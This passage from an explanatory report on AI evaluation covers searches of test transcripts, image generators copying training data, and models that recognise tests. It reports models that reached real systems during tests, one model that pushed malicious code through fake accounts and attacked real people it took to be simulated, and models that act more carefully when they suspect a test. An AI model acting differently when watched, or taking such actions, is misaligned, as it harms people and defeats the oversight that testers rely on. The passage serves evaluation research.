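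Simple searches for traces of an action can supplement graders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to find other cases in which its models had reached real systems during tests. The first search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access, including one incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matching transcripts. This second search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

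These checks detect only the changes that someone thought to look for, and most are useless for a chat reply, where the harm is in the text itself. A check of final results can also miss a failed attempt. If a maintainer rejects malicious code, the project ends up unchanged, so the tester has to record what the agent submitted as well as what happened to it.

### Copied images and recognized tests

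Image researchers can also check whether a generator copies its training images, which FID rewards. A generator that returned its training photographs would get a perfect FID of zero when compared with them. To find copies, Stein and colleagues took 100,000 images from each of their 41 generators and searched the training sets for near-identical pictures, comparing pixels instead of the Inception features that FID uses.

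Most of the CIFAR-10 generators copied some training images exactly. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of exact copying on the three other image sets, but up to 0.5% of the images from DiT, one of the best ImageNet generators, closely reconstructed a training image.

Three automatic scores for detecting copies did much worse. Stein and colleagues recalculated two of them using photographs that the generators had never seen in training, and the results hardly changed, so those scores must have measured something other than copying. The third score had little relation to the number of copies. The researchers recommend searching for copies directly, even though it is slow and needs careful tuning.

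A language model can also get a good score that is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere, if it detects that it is being tested and acts more carefully. Researchers can trace copied images because they have the training set, but a test transcript contains no record of what the model would have done outside the test. Suppose two models produce identical transcripts in a safety test, but only one behaves the same way in ordinary use. Any grader that reads only the transcripts must give both models the same score, even if it never makes a mistake.

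The effect on a score can be large. If a model recognizes a share r of the tests, then

measured failure rate = r × rate when it recognizes a test + (1 − r) × rate when it doesn't

If a model recognizes 80% of tests as tests and never fails those, but fails 5% of the rest, its measured failure rate is 1%. In ordinary use, where it has no reason to suspect a test, its failure rate could be 5%. A tester could try counting only conversations where the model shows no sign of recognizing the test, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

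Recent models respond to such cues. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated much less in one environment when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. In AISI's replay, Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the attack, which looks like a clear improvement on earlier Claude models, though Järviniemi and colleagues think part of it may come from the model's greater awareness that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for the results to mean much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' better behavior.

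A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly on the grounds that they were simulated. The failure rate from an obviously artificial test could therefore be too low if the model thinks someone is checking its conduct, or too high if it thinks nothing it does is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated, since models sometimes say this in real use too. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model has recognized the test.

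This problem also affects broader judgments about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this part of the report for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, so their review is no substitute for new tests.

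More realistic tests should help, and AISI is working on them. Records of real use should also help, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. But each new generation of models may be better at noticing signs of a simulation, so a test that fooled one model may not fool the next.

### How slowly repairs spread

In 2023, Stein and colleagues called for researchers to stop using the Inception network in any image metric. Three years later, researchers still reported FID scores from that network for new generators. Even Yang and colleagues, who introduced FDr6, reported FID beside it. FID probably persists partly because earlier papers used it, so researchers who drop it can't easily compare their results with those papers.

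The repairs for graders are spreading slowly too. Fiedler says it is common practice to report raw grades without a correction or a confidence interval, almost fifty years after Rogan and Gladen published their formula. PPI is still rare in applied research, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), because each statistical test needs its own code. That paper presents a program, evalstats, which applies PPI automatically once it has at least 15 human labels.

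Safety testers have less reason than image researchers to keep using an old score, since their scores already stop being comparable whenever a grader changes. Getting enough labels is a bigger obstacle than the software. The program can run with fifteen labels, but measuring a failure rate of 1% takes far more.
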